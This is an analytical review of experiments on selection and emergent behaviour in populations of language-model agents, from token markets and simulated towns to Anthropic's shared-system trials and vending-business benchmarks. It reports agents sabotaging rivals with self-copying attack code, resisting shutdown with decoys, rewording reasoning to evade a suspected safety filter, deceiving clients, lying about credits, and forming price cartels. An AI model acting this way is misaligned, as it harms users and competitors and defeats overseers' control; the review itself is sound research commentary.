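Accuracy fell in the token market because accuracy and token use are correlated traits. They share a basis, so selection on one also changes the other. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and about as strong within each market and in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create it. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate thinking stage, so Claude could work through a long multiplication only by writing the steps in its answer, and a prompt that forbids this leaves it close to guessing.

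Biologists have an equation for this kind of side effect, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold used in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983). For accuracy (*A*) and token use (*T*), it gives the change in average accuracy over one generation as

*V* × *β*ₐ + *C* × *β*ₜ.

Here *V* is the heritable variance in accuracy and *C* is the heritable covariance between accuracy and token use, which is positive if prompts that raise one tend to raise the other. The two *β*s measure how strongly fitness depends on each trait when the other stays the same.

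In the token market, two agents that use the same number of tokens earn the same amount, even if one is always right and the other always wrong. So *β*ₐ is zero and the first term disappears. Using more tokens reduces profit, so *β*ₜ is negative. Since *C* is positive, the second term is negative and average accuracy falls. If both traits are measured in standard deviations and their heritable correlation is also 0.82, selection that lowers average token use by half a standard deviation lowers average accuracy by 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 standard deviations.

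Pilgrim and colleagues cite Lande and Arnold's equation but don't fit it to their data. Their figure of 0.82 describes how agents behaved, which depends on luck as well as inheritance. The equation also leaves out any bias in mutation, and the neutral condition suggests there was some. So the equation explains why accuracy fell, but it can't predict that accuracy would end at 10%.

The correlation need not hold for every agent. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and right, and charging it for tokens would probably do little harm. The researchers chose this pair of traits because other work had already linked written reasoning to accuracy. They expect other correlations to be harder to foresee, and give the example of models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

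### Optimisation above the individual agent

Pilgrim and colleagues describe the process as optimisation "above the level of the individual agent". Each agent kept the same prompt for as long as it lasted, so the mix of prompts in the population changed but no individual agent adapted. The result looks like reward hacking, in which a system obtains a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. But these agents had no reward to pursue and no way of knowing that tokens cost anything, so they could not have been scheming to save money. Their cheap, useless answers resemble the selfish behaviour that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects natural selection to produce, though no agent here was acting in its own interest.

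The population clearly adapts as if it had a goal that none of its members has. It is less clear that nobody was in charge, because the researchers set the prices and wrote the rule for choosing parents, which makes this a breeder scenario. They contrast their market with methods that specify a fitness function, but they acknowledge that it resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. They knew that the two traits were linked, so the collapse hardly surprised them. A firm that set the same prices only to save money might not foresee it.

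A sceptic could object that no real customer would keep paying 100 units for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues partly agree that poor performers seem less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work, but add that in some fields verification is impossible or nobody does it. They didn't test a market that prices both accuracy and token use, but their averages allow a rough estimate. With both rules at full strength, an agent with 94% accuracy and 443 tokens would lose about 373 units a round, while one with 10% accuracy and 160 tokens would lose 510. Both would go bankrupt, but the accurate agent would last longer, so selection would probably favour accuracy.

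The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers had used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They did not let the agents talk, trade or set prices, so that they could isolate selection from strategy. This leaves out much of what happens in real markets, including the price-fixing that Claude agents have shown elsewhere.

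### Cooperation, deception and imitation

In other experiments, agents respond to each other. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind, on inherited strategies for cooperation, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, donors choose how much to give to a recipient, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but donors can see how recipients have treated others, so agents can benefit from generosity only through reputation. After twelve rounds, the richest six survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developed increasingly complex ways of punishing free riders. It didn't grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Results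 also differed between runs of the same model. The agents knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for selection. The experiment also had no neutral condition, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the models may simply have tended to rewrite strategies in a particular direction.

In *Evolving Deception*, two agents compete for a contract, and a client played by GPT-4o chooses between them without seeing what either can really do. An agent then reflects on the session and rewrites its own instructions once, so it adapts without any selection among agents. The agents already deceived at high rates before this revision. When they had permission to deceive, the revision raised the win rate of one model, Qwen3-Max, from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims than before, though they may also have improved in other ways. The experiment shows that deception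 can increase after a single experience of competition if the client can't check what bidders say. It can't establish the paper's claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a biologists' term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common, because there is no population in which an alternative could spread.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences and found that misbehaviour rose along with success. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, although an increase that large may reflect a low starting level. Misbehaviour rose even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. As with the bidders, the models changed through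 adaptation, not selection. Deception may have increased because it won audiences directly, or because it accompanied some other trait that did, such as a more emphatic style. In Lande and Arnold's terms, the paired figures don't show which trait's *β* is responsible. The difference matters because fact-checking by the audience would remove a direct advantage but might not remove a side effect.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who imitate each other. Three models wrote strategies for three games in which individual and group interests conflict, with instructions to favour either the group or themselves. Users played in groups of 4 or 64, and were more likely to copy another user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. In one game, the program doubles each contribution of one unit and divides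 it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. After 2,000 generations with groups of 4, 40% of users still had assistants that favoured the group, and welfare was 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of 64, those figures were 11% and 4%. Welfare was also much lower in large groups in the other two games. These differences appeared even though selection was fairly weak. A user copied someone with equal earnings half the time, and the largest possible difference in earnings raised that chance only to 73%. The researchers supplied both attitudes at the start, and mutation could only swap one for the other, so the study shows which attitude spreads but doesn't explain how selfishness arises.

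Competition doesn't always favour the worst-behaved type. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs to play on their behalf and let them read each other's code from earlier rounds. Some agents were told to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The researchers measured each type's average payoff against the others and put these averages into the replicator equation. In a game about collecting coins, the score-maximisers eliminated both other types from every starting mixture. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, a population of honest agents and a population of deceivers were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which prevailed. These results were calculated from measured payoffs, and no population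 of agents actually evolved.

### Specialists that designers supplied and specialists that appeared later

These experiments could provide little evidence about roles, because the arithmetic agents all had the same job and the researchers chose the types in the social games in advance. Two systems from 2026 instead evolve agents that work together on larger tasks.

In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step. Each agent decides from its prompt whether it is relevant to the current situation, and the highest bidder among those that volunteer takes the step. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent collects the reward for the result. Suppose a planner wins the first auction with a bid of 3, and an executor wins the second with a bid of 5 and earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and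 receives 5 from the executor, for a profit of 2. The executor pays 5 and receives 10, for a profit of 5. An agent can therefore profit from useful preparatory work even if it never receives the reward itself.

Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear. A new agent's prompt is either a varied copy of a rich agent's prompt or a corrected version of a failing agent's. The first time a new agent volunteers, it bids slightly more than its competitors, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid then stays fixed, and it survives only if it earns enough to cover what it pays.

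The designers supplied the initial division of labour in every task. For mathematics, they created planners, executors and verifiers, and limited each to short outputs. The table shows the roles in the other four tasks and what changed as the populations evolved.

| Task | Roles supplied at the start | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | One kind of specialist for each tool | Some specialists multiplied and became more exact |
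| Scientific questions | Background, planning, execution, checking and answering | Executors took over some of the checking |
| Chip design | Historians, planners and executors | Different lineages prospered on different problems |
| Improving a data-transfer program | Reading, planning, editing, building, evaluating and submitting | Several roles added cheap checks before costly steps |

The clearest change came in a run on scientific questions. One lineage of executors began with four general instructions and ended with eight, including instructions to check that there were enough equations to find the unknowns and that the result satisfied those equations. An early question took ten steps and used all five kinds of agent, with a verifier acting after each piece of work. A later one took three steps, from planner to executor to answer, although verifiers could still have bid. Qi and colleagues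 infer that executors had absorbed part of the verifiers' work. The questions differed in difficulty, though, and another late question took ten steps. Nobody had assigned the checking to executors, so this is a new division of labour among existing roles.

The researchers also tested whether specialists would survive competition from a generalist. In financial research, they added an agent that could use all four tools. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to roughly five to eight agents each. This is fairly good evidence that the market didn't automatically favour broader abilities. But the designers limited each specialist to one tool, so none could have become a generalist even if that had been profitable.

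Specialisation also didn't always make the group better than a single agent. On mathematics, populations built on a small Llama model averaged 43.9% across runs, below the 51.9% scored by one copy of the model working without restrictions, though the best population reached 57.0%. In financial research the average was 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with every tool, but the test had just twenty questions. Performance there dropped to 33.5% when the researchers stopped successful agents from being copied, which suggests that selection contributed to the result.

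*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolved whole teams instead of individual agents. Each team passes on its full description, including its prompts, models, tools and lines of communication. A separate language model, the meta-model, reads records of how a team performed and rewrites its description, and another model scores the result. The starting pool contained teams designed by people, including a voting team with six identical workers and a debating team with nineteen agents.

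Some of the resulting teams had roles that no team in the pool had. On one logic problem, five of the six voting workers made the same mistake with brackets, and the agent that counted the votes recovered the right answer by running the code itself. The meta-model then replaced the six workers with two different solvers and a dedicated verifier. For long calculations, it introduced a decomposer to split up the problem, solvers for the parts and a combiner for the results. Teams typically shrank to between three and five agents, each with its own function.

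The meta-model created these new specialists by diagnosing a failure and writing the role into a prompt, much as a human manager might. They did not arise from agents competing for work, so they don't meet the definition of an unspecified role, even though no person specified them. It is also unclear at which step they entered, because Hu and colleagues' mutation rules forbid adding or removing agents. The human designs in the pool still mattered a great deal. After five steps of evolution, the system scored 47.6% on a set of reasoning problems when it started from those designs, and 33.5% when it started from nothing.

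## Open-ended societies of language-model agents

Economy of Minds and EvoMAS gave their agents problems to solve and scored the results. Other projects put language-model agents in a shared space without a common task and record what they do for days or weeks. Their reports describe agents acting as prophets, poets, arsonists and reformers, in many cases without being assigned the role. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about such characters, so the agents may be imitating them for reasons unrelated to competition.

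### Six clusters of agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. The agents connect to it through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets language models act on other platforms. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) studied 90,704 active agents on the site over about three weeks in January and February 2026.

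Yee and Koh built a network from replies and mentions and measured each agent's position in it in five ways: how much attention it received, how much it gave, how often it linked otherwise separate agents, how closely its contacts were connected to each other, and how influential those contacts were. A program then grouped agents with similar measures. They tried every number of clusters from three to eight and kept six, which gave the highest silhouette score, 0.914.

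The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each agent, *a* is its average distance from the other agents in its cluster, and *b* is its average distance from the agents in the nearest other cluster. The agent's score is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*.

An agent's score is close to 1 if the agent is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if it is nearer to another one. The overall score is the average over all agents, so the largest cluster has the most influence.

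| Cluster | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity periphery | 84,822 | 93.5% |
| Active contributors | 4,482 | 4.9% |
| Specialised connectors | 1,322 | 1.5% |
| High-centrality hubs | 66 | 0.07% |
| Super-connectors | 11 | 0.01% |
| Outlier | 1 | under 0.01% |

For example, if agents in the periphery averaged 0.95 and the remaining 6.5% averaged only 0.40, the overall score would still be 0.914. So the score mainly shows that tens of thousands of barely active agents resemble each other, as Yee and Koh acknowledge. One of the six "roles" has a single member. A different clustering method, also set to six clusters, produced groupings that only moderately matched the first method's.

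The clusters also describe how connected agents are rather than what they do. When Yee and Koh sorted agents by behaviour, 91.0% were generalists and 8.4% were initiators, which start many discussions. Three more specialised categories together made up less than 1%. Both methods summarise an agent's activity over the whole period, so they can't show whether it did the same thing from week to week, as it must to have a role that nobody specified.

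Cooperation was rare and mostly unsuccessful. Among 60,045 technical threads, Yee and Koh found 164 in which at least three agents exchanged five or more comments over at least half an hour. They scored these threads from 0 to 1, and only 11 reached 0.5. On average, the 164 threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below single-agent threads of similar length. Yee and Koh point out that groups may have taken on harder problems. Code, tests and valid syntax also make up 70% of the score, so a group that solved a problem in plain words could score no more than 0.3.

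Agents did copy some of each other's phrases. Of 10,323 chains of repetition, about 97% were memes or other text, 317 involved skills and only six involved behaviour. But the method counts any sequence of two to five words that two agents share, and agents trained on similar text could easily produce the same two words without copying.

People at least run the agents on Moltbook, using hardware they control. Yee and Koh's network measures can't distinguish an agent that started discussions on its own from one whose owner told it to. The archive also doesn't record which model each agent uses. Even the clearest roles on the site may therefore have come from owners' instructions or from differences between models.

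### Birth, death and inheritance in TerraLingua

TerraLingua, developed by researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, comes much closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They use energy at every time step and regain it by eating. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or reaches the age of 100 steps. It can give energy to neighbours, take it from them, or use it to produce a child. It can also leave artefacts, pieces of text that other agents can read, change or destroy, even after the author has died.

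In the main version, each agent has seven personality traits, such as openness and dominance, with values between −1 and 1. A child inherits its parent's values, and each value has a 50% chance of a small random change. The researchers wrote the rules of reproduction, but nobody scores the agents. Agents that gather more energy can have more children, so with this variation and inheritance, selection could occur. But the main results in *TerraLingua* don't establish that any trait affected how many children agents had, or that any trait spread. The researchers also ran no neutral condition.

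Artefacts can evolve separately from agents because agents copy, revise and combine them. The researchers used Claude models to infer which artefacts derived from which. In the main version, the longest line of descent in a run averaged 175 steps. Most new artefacts were near-repeats, and only 0.4% scored medium or high for novelty.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table shows the six versions for which they report averages.

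| Version | Change from the main version | Average length of run (steps) | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | The prompt gives only physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | The prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Long memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
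| Inert | Agents can't see existing artefacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The prompt in the creative version encouraged agents to write. They wrote so much that they neglected to eat and reproduce, and their populations soon died out.

Claude also read the agents' logs and classified their behaviour. Specialisation was common in every version except the inert one, where groups also divided labour least. In another version, one artefact was a guide that divided labour by personality, recommending exploration to agents with high openness and route-planning to conscientious ones. The researchers didn't assign those jobs, but they had supplied the personality labels, and the model had already learned what people with such labels are supposed to be good at.

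Specialisation was also common in a version without personalities. Those agents had no inherited traits that could make one lineage more successful than another, so selection among agents can't explain their specialisation.

The average artefact reached 41% of the agents in its community and 6% of those outside. This pattern resembles a group memory, although some difference was inevitable because the program defined communities partly by which agents met and exchanged artefacts. Even a shared memory does not meet the tests of integration that researchers use to decide whether a group is itself an agent.

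### Stories from TerraLingua's public version

Cognizant opened a version of TerraLingua to the public in summer 2026. According to its report *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026), staff planted a joke scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. A faction of 675 "Destroyers" then deleted 98.6% of the text. The descendants of another agent wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations. A third lineage introduced breeding quotas, and some of its members wrote manifestos against them.

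Cognizant says that nobody designed these behaviours, although its own staff had started the religion. The stories all come from the company's account of a single world, with no second run to test which of them would happen again. The research paper's results may not apply to that world, because the two versions seem to have different rules. Agents in the paper reproduce alone, whereas those in the stories look for mates.

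Breeding quotas are the best candidate for an idea favoured by selection. If a lineage's texts persuade its members to reproduce, it will have more descendants to read them, wherever the idea came from. Yet Cognizant reports that the two most widely read artefacts in this culture were manifestos against breeding, which should do badly by the same reasoning. An idea can also spread to readers in other families, as it does among people. Comparing the number of surviving children in families with and without quotas would show whether the quotas gave a lineage an advantage.

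### Crime and government in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study in a simulated world of the same name. Ten agents live for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. They need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it runs out, but the world so far has no births. Every few days, the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves more credits. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

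The company Emergence AI set up five towns that differed only in the model behind the agents. The table combines the paper's figures with crime counts from Fortune (2026) and SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*.

| Model | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead in about a week) | 2 |
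| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 |

Agents could vote to create new agents, but none appeared in any town, even though the mixed town approved one and prepared a welcome for it. Because agents were not copied, the population could only shrink, so the towns showed nothing like the accumulation of changes in Tierra or the arithmetic market.

The prompts also assigned each agent a profession and a long-term goal, and some encouraged harmful behaviour. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can", and the conflict mediator's recommended physical confrontations. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime nevertheless depended on the model and not on the assigned role. They cite the risk researcher, which broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when running on Claude in the mixed town and in 3.6% when running on Grok in the Grok town. But the two agents also had different neighbours,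 which could explain some of the difference.

Three of the mixed town's agents ran on Gemini. Flora, the resource strategist, committed 114 violations and Mira, the behaviour analyst, committed 102. Anchor, the conflict mediator, committed only three, although its prompt recommended confrontation. The model alone can't explain this difference, and the prompts would lead one to expect a different pattern. SAN reports that Flora and Mira had labelled each other as romantic partners before they began burning buildings. Their criminal partnership is probably the closest thing in the study to a role nobody specified, though it also resembles familiar stories about couples who commit crimes together.

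Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they publish figures from only one run of each, so readers cannot tell whether a pair like Flora and Mira appears regularly or appeared only once.

The second study, which Emergence AI released in September 2026, used newer models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns that started on 29 June, seven with one model each and one with a mixture. This suggests a single run per model. *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that the agents again had roles and an overall goal. The Grok town again died out on the fourth day, which is some evidence that outcomes repeat, at least for models from the same company.

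This time the researchers also staged three attacks: phishing messages on day 4, a false notice on day 10 that human lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI projects, including the town, and a tool on day 13 for reading other agents' private diaries. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in one scenario accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive. They were responding to a threat the researchers had written, not pursuing a goal that competition had produced.

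The agents' shared vocabulary is better evidence that something spread from agent to agent. Individual agents coined expressions and others adopted them, so there was variation and copying. In the Mistral town, agents repeated the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times as a reminder that the common record preserves past actions. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* says that 40% of messages in the Gemini town, 35% in the GPT town and 30% in the Claude town were judged unintelligible. Other language models made that judgement, so the figures don't measure how many messages human readers couldn't understand. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* gives higher figures, up to 55% for Gemini, which appear to be peaks. Whether some phrases spread because they were useful, for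 instance by discouraging theft, is unknown.

### Roles recalled from human text

The main alternative to competition as an explanation is that language models learned from their training data how traders, priests and rebels behave, and need only a few cues to imitate them. Tierra's parasites had no such data to draw on. Timing in the newer experiments supports this explanation, because the behaviour appeared so early that selection could hardly have produced it. By the fourth step of one TerraLingua run, when every agent had lived less than a twentieth of its maximum lifespan, an artefact read "This area is under my control". In the Grok town, agents were punching each other within hours, and the Claude town adopted twelve measures on its first day.

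But recall and competition can work together. In the Core War experiment, a language model proposed changes to warriors, and battles determined which warriors lasted. A model could likewise take the idea of a tax collector from human history, and the role could then persist because it benefited the agents who held it. Showing that a role came from text would explain how it first appeared, but not why it lasted or spread.

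Several controls would help to separate the two explanations.

| Control | If the role is recalled | If competition produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents each other's histories | It stays with the model and prompt | It moves with the history |
| Remove scarcity | It remains | It weakens or disappears |
| Change the base model | It changes | Similar roles return |

Neither the first Emergence World study nor the eight versions of TerraLingua exchanged or shuffled agents' histories. The inert version of TerraLingua comes closest to such a test, because it cut agents off from what others had written. Division of labour fell, which would be surprising if each agent recalled a role by itself. But artefacts may matter because they contain cues, such as a guide with instructions for a conscientious agent to plan routes. Exchanging histories would have the same weakness if the histories named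 the roles. Shuffling only the record of which actions had succeeded, while leaving the events in place, would be more informative.

TerraLingua did vary how scarce food was. Agents in its abundant version also had a longer memory, so the right comparison is with the version that had long memory and scarce food. Specialisation was common in both, which suggests that scarcity didn't cause it. Groups were also most aggressive and territorial when food was plentiful, the opposite of what we'd expect if hunger made agents fight. But agents in the abundant version could still starve, so abundance reduced competition without removing it.

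Emergence World tested different base models with the same town, prompts and shortage of credits. One model's agents governed themselves peacefully, while another's died out in four days. The choice of model clearly had a large effect, though this may reflect how companies trained their models to behave more than the text the models learned from. All eight versions of TerraLingua used the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and *TerraLingua* attributes its agents' general cooperativeness to how that model was trained to behave.

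Some agents in four of the five towns, running on different models, falsely claimed to have no credits when they asked for help. Akkil and colleagues found this by checking the agents' pleas against the record of credits. There were 18 messages with false claims in the Claude town, which had no crimes, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. Competition may explain the pattern, because a shortage of credits makes begging profitable whatever the model. But the models were also trained on many of the same stories about beggars who hide their money, and changing the model doesn't remove that influence.

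A stricter test would keep the rules and payoffs but replace words such as "energy", "steal" and "reproduce" with meaningless labels. Agents would face the same competition with far fewer cues about which role to take. If thieves and traders still appeared, but later than they do with the original words, competition would be a much more convincing explanation.

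## Anthropic's experiments with Claude agents in shared systems

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes experiments with agents that all ran on versions of Claude, usually the same version within a group. Most of them had ordinary tasks, such as rewriting a program or looking for bugs, whereas the agents in Emergence World had professions, long-term goals and a town full of cues about which role to play.

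### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The conflict experiment used three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a program written in Python, and Anthropic asked one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, no copy had any indication that the others existed. Anthropic watched each trio for four hours and ran 120 of these episodes per model.

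Each agent was trying to replace the same program, so progress by one undid the work of another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down rival programs, cut off each other's access, disguised what they were doing and wrote attack programs that copied themselves.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: one agent won by force, by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the fight was still going on after four hours. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force. These two older models also left dozens of episodes unsettled. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Opus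 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure describes how conflicts ended and is little evidence of how peaceful the agents were. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also resort to force sooner. It suspects that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

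In many truces, the agents apologised in writing, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the version that performed best. A Rust agent that proposed such a contest expected to win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing a measure that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave way. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that this peaceful settlement left two of the three users without the work they had asked for.

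### Rivalry without reproduction

This resembles a struggle for existence, in that three versions of a program competed for a place that only one could fill, and their makers defended them against removal. But an agent that won by force did not make the next trio any more forceful, because each episode began with fresh copies of the same model. The agents in a trio also started out identical except for the language in their instructions, so selection had very little variation to act on.

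The sabotage programs are a partial exception, because some of them did copy themselves. If agents rewrote programs that rivals found and removed, the hardest to find would have lasted longest, which could count as selection among programs. But Anthropic didn't trace which programs descended from which, and the agents' reasoning is a simpler explanation for how the attacks improved.

The agents became rivals because their instructions conflicted. If all three had been working towards Rust, they would have had much less to fight about. Anthropic had also given them full administrative control of the shared machine, which they needed to lock each other out. These two conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fight in practice.

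Anthropic also found an unplanned conflict between agents while monitoring internal use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, describes how faulty software accidentally started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder to work on mathematics problems. The agents shared files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, using disguised names and decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them, so they changed their vocabulary.

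One agent's solution to a mathematics problem doesn't prevent another agent from finding one, so incompatible goals can't explain this fight as they explain the first. It is closer to the competition over limited resources that ecologists study. The agents may have resisted being shut down only because it kept them from finishing their task, so their resistance doesn't show that they had acquired a separate goal of staying alive. An agent that kept defending itself after handing in its answer would be evidence of such a goal. Anthropic reports only this one instance.

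### Specialists in a search for software flaws

In another experiment, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had the same prompt and a shared forum, and each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each in a part of the code that Anthropic had chosen.

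The agents in the group built tools for themselves and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw-finding. Anthropic doesn't name these specialities or report how many agents specialised or for how long. Nobody assigned the specialities, so they may be unspecified roles, but that depends on whether they were stable.

The arbiter and the forum may explain why agents would specialise here but not when several of them answer the same mathematics problem. The arbiter rejected duplicates, so an agent gained nothing by reporting a flaw that another had already found. The forum showed agents what the others were doing. Together these rewarded agents for looking for something different, as crowding did in the two fields.

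The group running on Mythos Preview found far more flaws than the independent agents did, but it used about four times as many tokens.

| | Group with forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The last row is the fairer comparison because about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. On core code alone, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the same number of tokens. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, and the independent agents found nine that the group's much larger search had missed.

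Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. This experiment is a weak test of that prediction, because the group's members could both communicate and choose where to look, while the independent agents could do neither. Agents that could choose where to look but had no forum might have found just as many flaws outside the core code.

### Territories, crowding and lost information

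Agents find it harder to divide work when the parts depend on each other. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. One version of the prompt told them to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

The choice of model affected how agents shared the code. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with other changes to the same files. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to files they had written. This is a little like the populations in Neural MMO that kept to separate regions, although here the separation may just be a habit of the model. Only Sonnet 5 agents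 worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

Identical agents can also be slow to differentiate. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. As in the server experiment, the identical agents had no basis for acting differently from each other. The agents searching for flaws, by contrast, had the forum, and after a while each also had its own history of tools and findings.

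Groups can also fail to use information that their members have, even when the members share a goal and can talk. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence for the right one was known only to individual agents. For most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of 400 episodes, while Mythos 5's groups did so in about 85%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

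### Price-fixing among competitors

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game called Bertrand competition. All of them paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. In the standard version of the game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until prices are close to cost. Agents with a private channel avoided this because they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent had offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". If the others had accepted, the agents would have divided the market by bargaining, with no need for any seller to be driven out.

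When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but fierce competition also produces identical prices when it pushes every seller's price close to cost. The matching is evidence of collusion only if prices stayed well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high they were.

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has studied price-fixing in a more complex simulation. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported that this setup leads to price wars, in an article on the cartel formed by Opus 4.6. The agents' prompt in the Arena states that only the most profitable will continue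 after a year and that the others will be shut down.

The arithmetic market was almost the reverse. Selection by its payment rules changed a population whose members did not know they could go bankrupt. Agents in the Arena know about the threat from the start, but winners leave no copies for the next run, so any lying or price fixing comes from how the model responds to the situation.

### What changed when Anthropic left out some training

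Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, so the company left it out of the new model's training. Andon Labs then tested Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2 and found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these practices, Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and as far as the testers could tell, it no longer lied. In one case, it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed price.

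Opus 4.8 was much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. At maximum reasoning effort, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At a lower setting, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that at the maximum setting Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it kept running out of memory and had to condense its notes.

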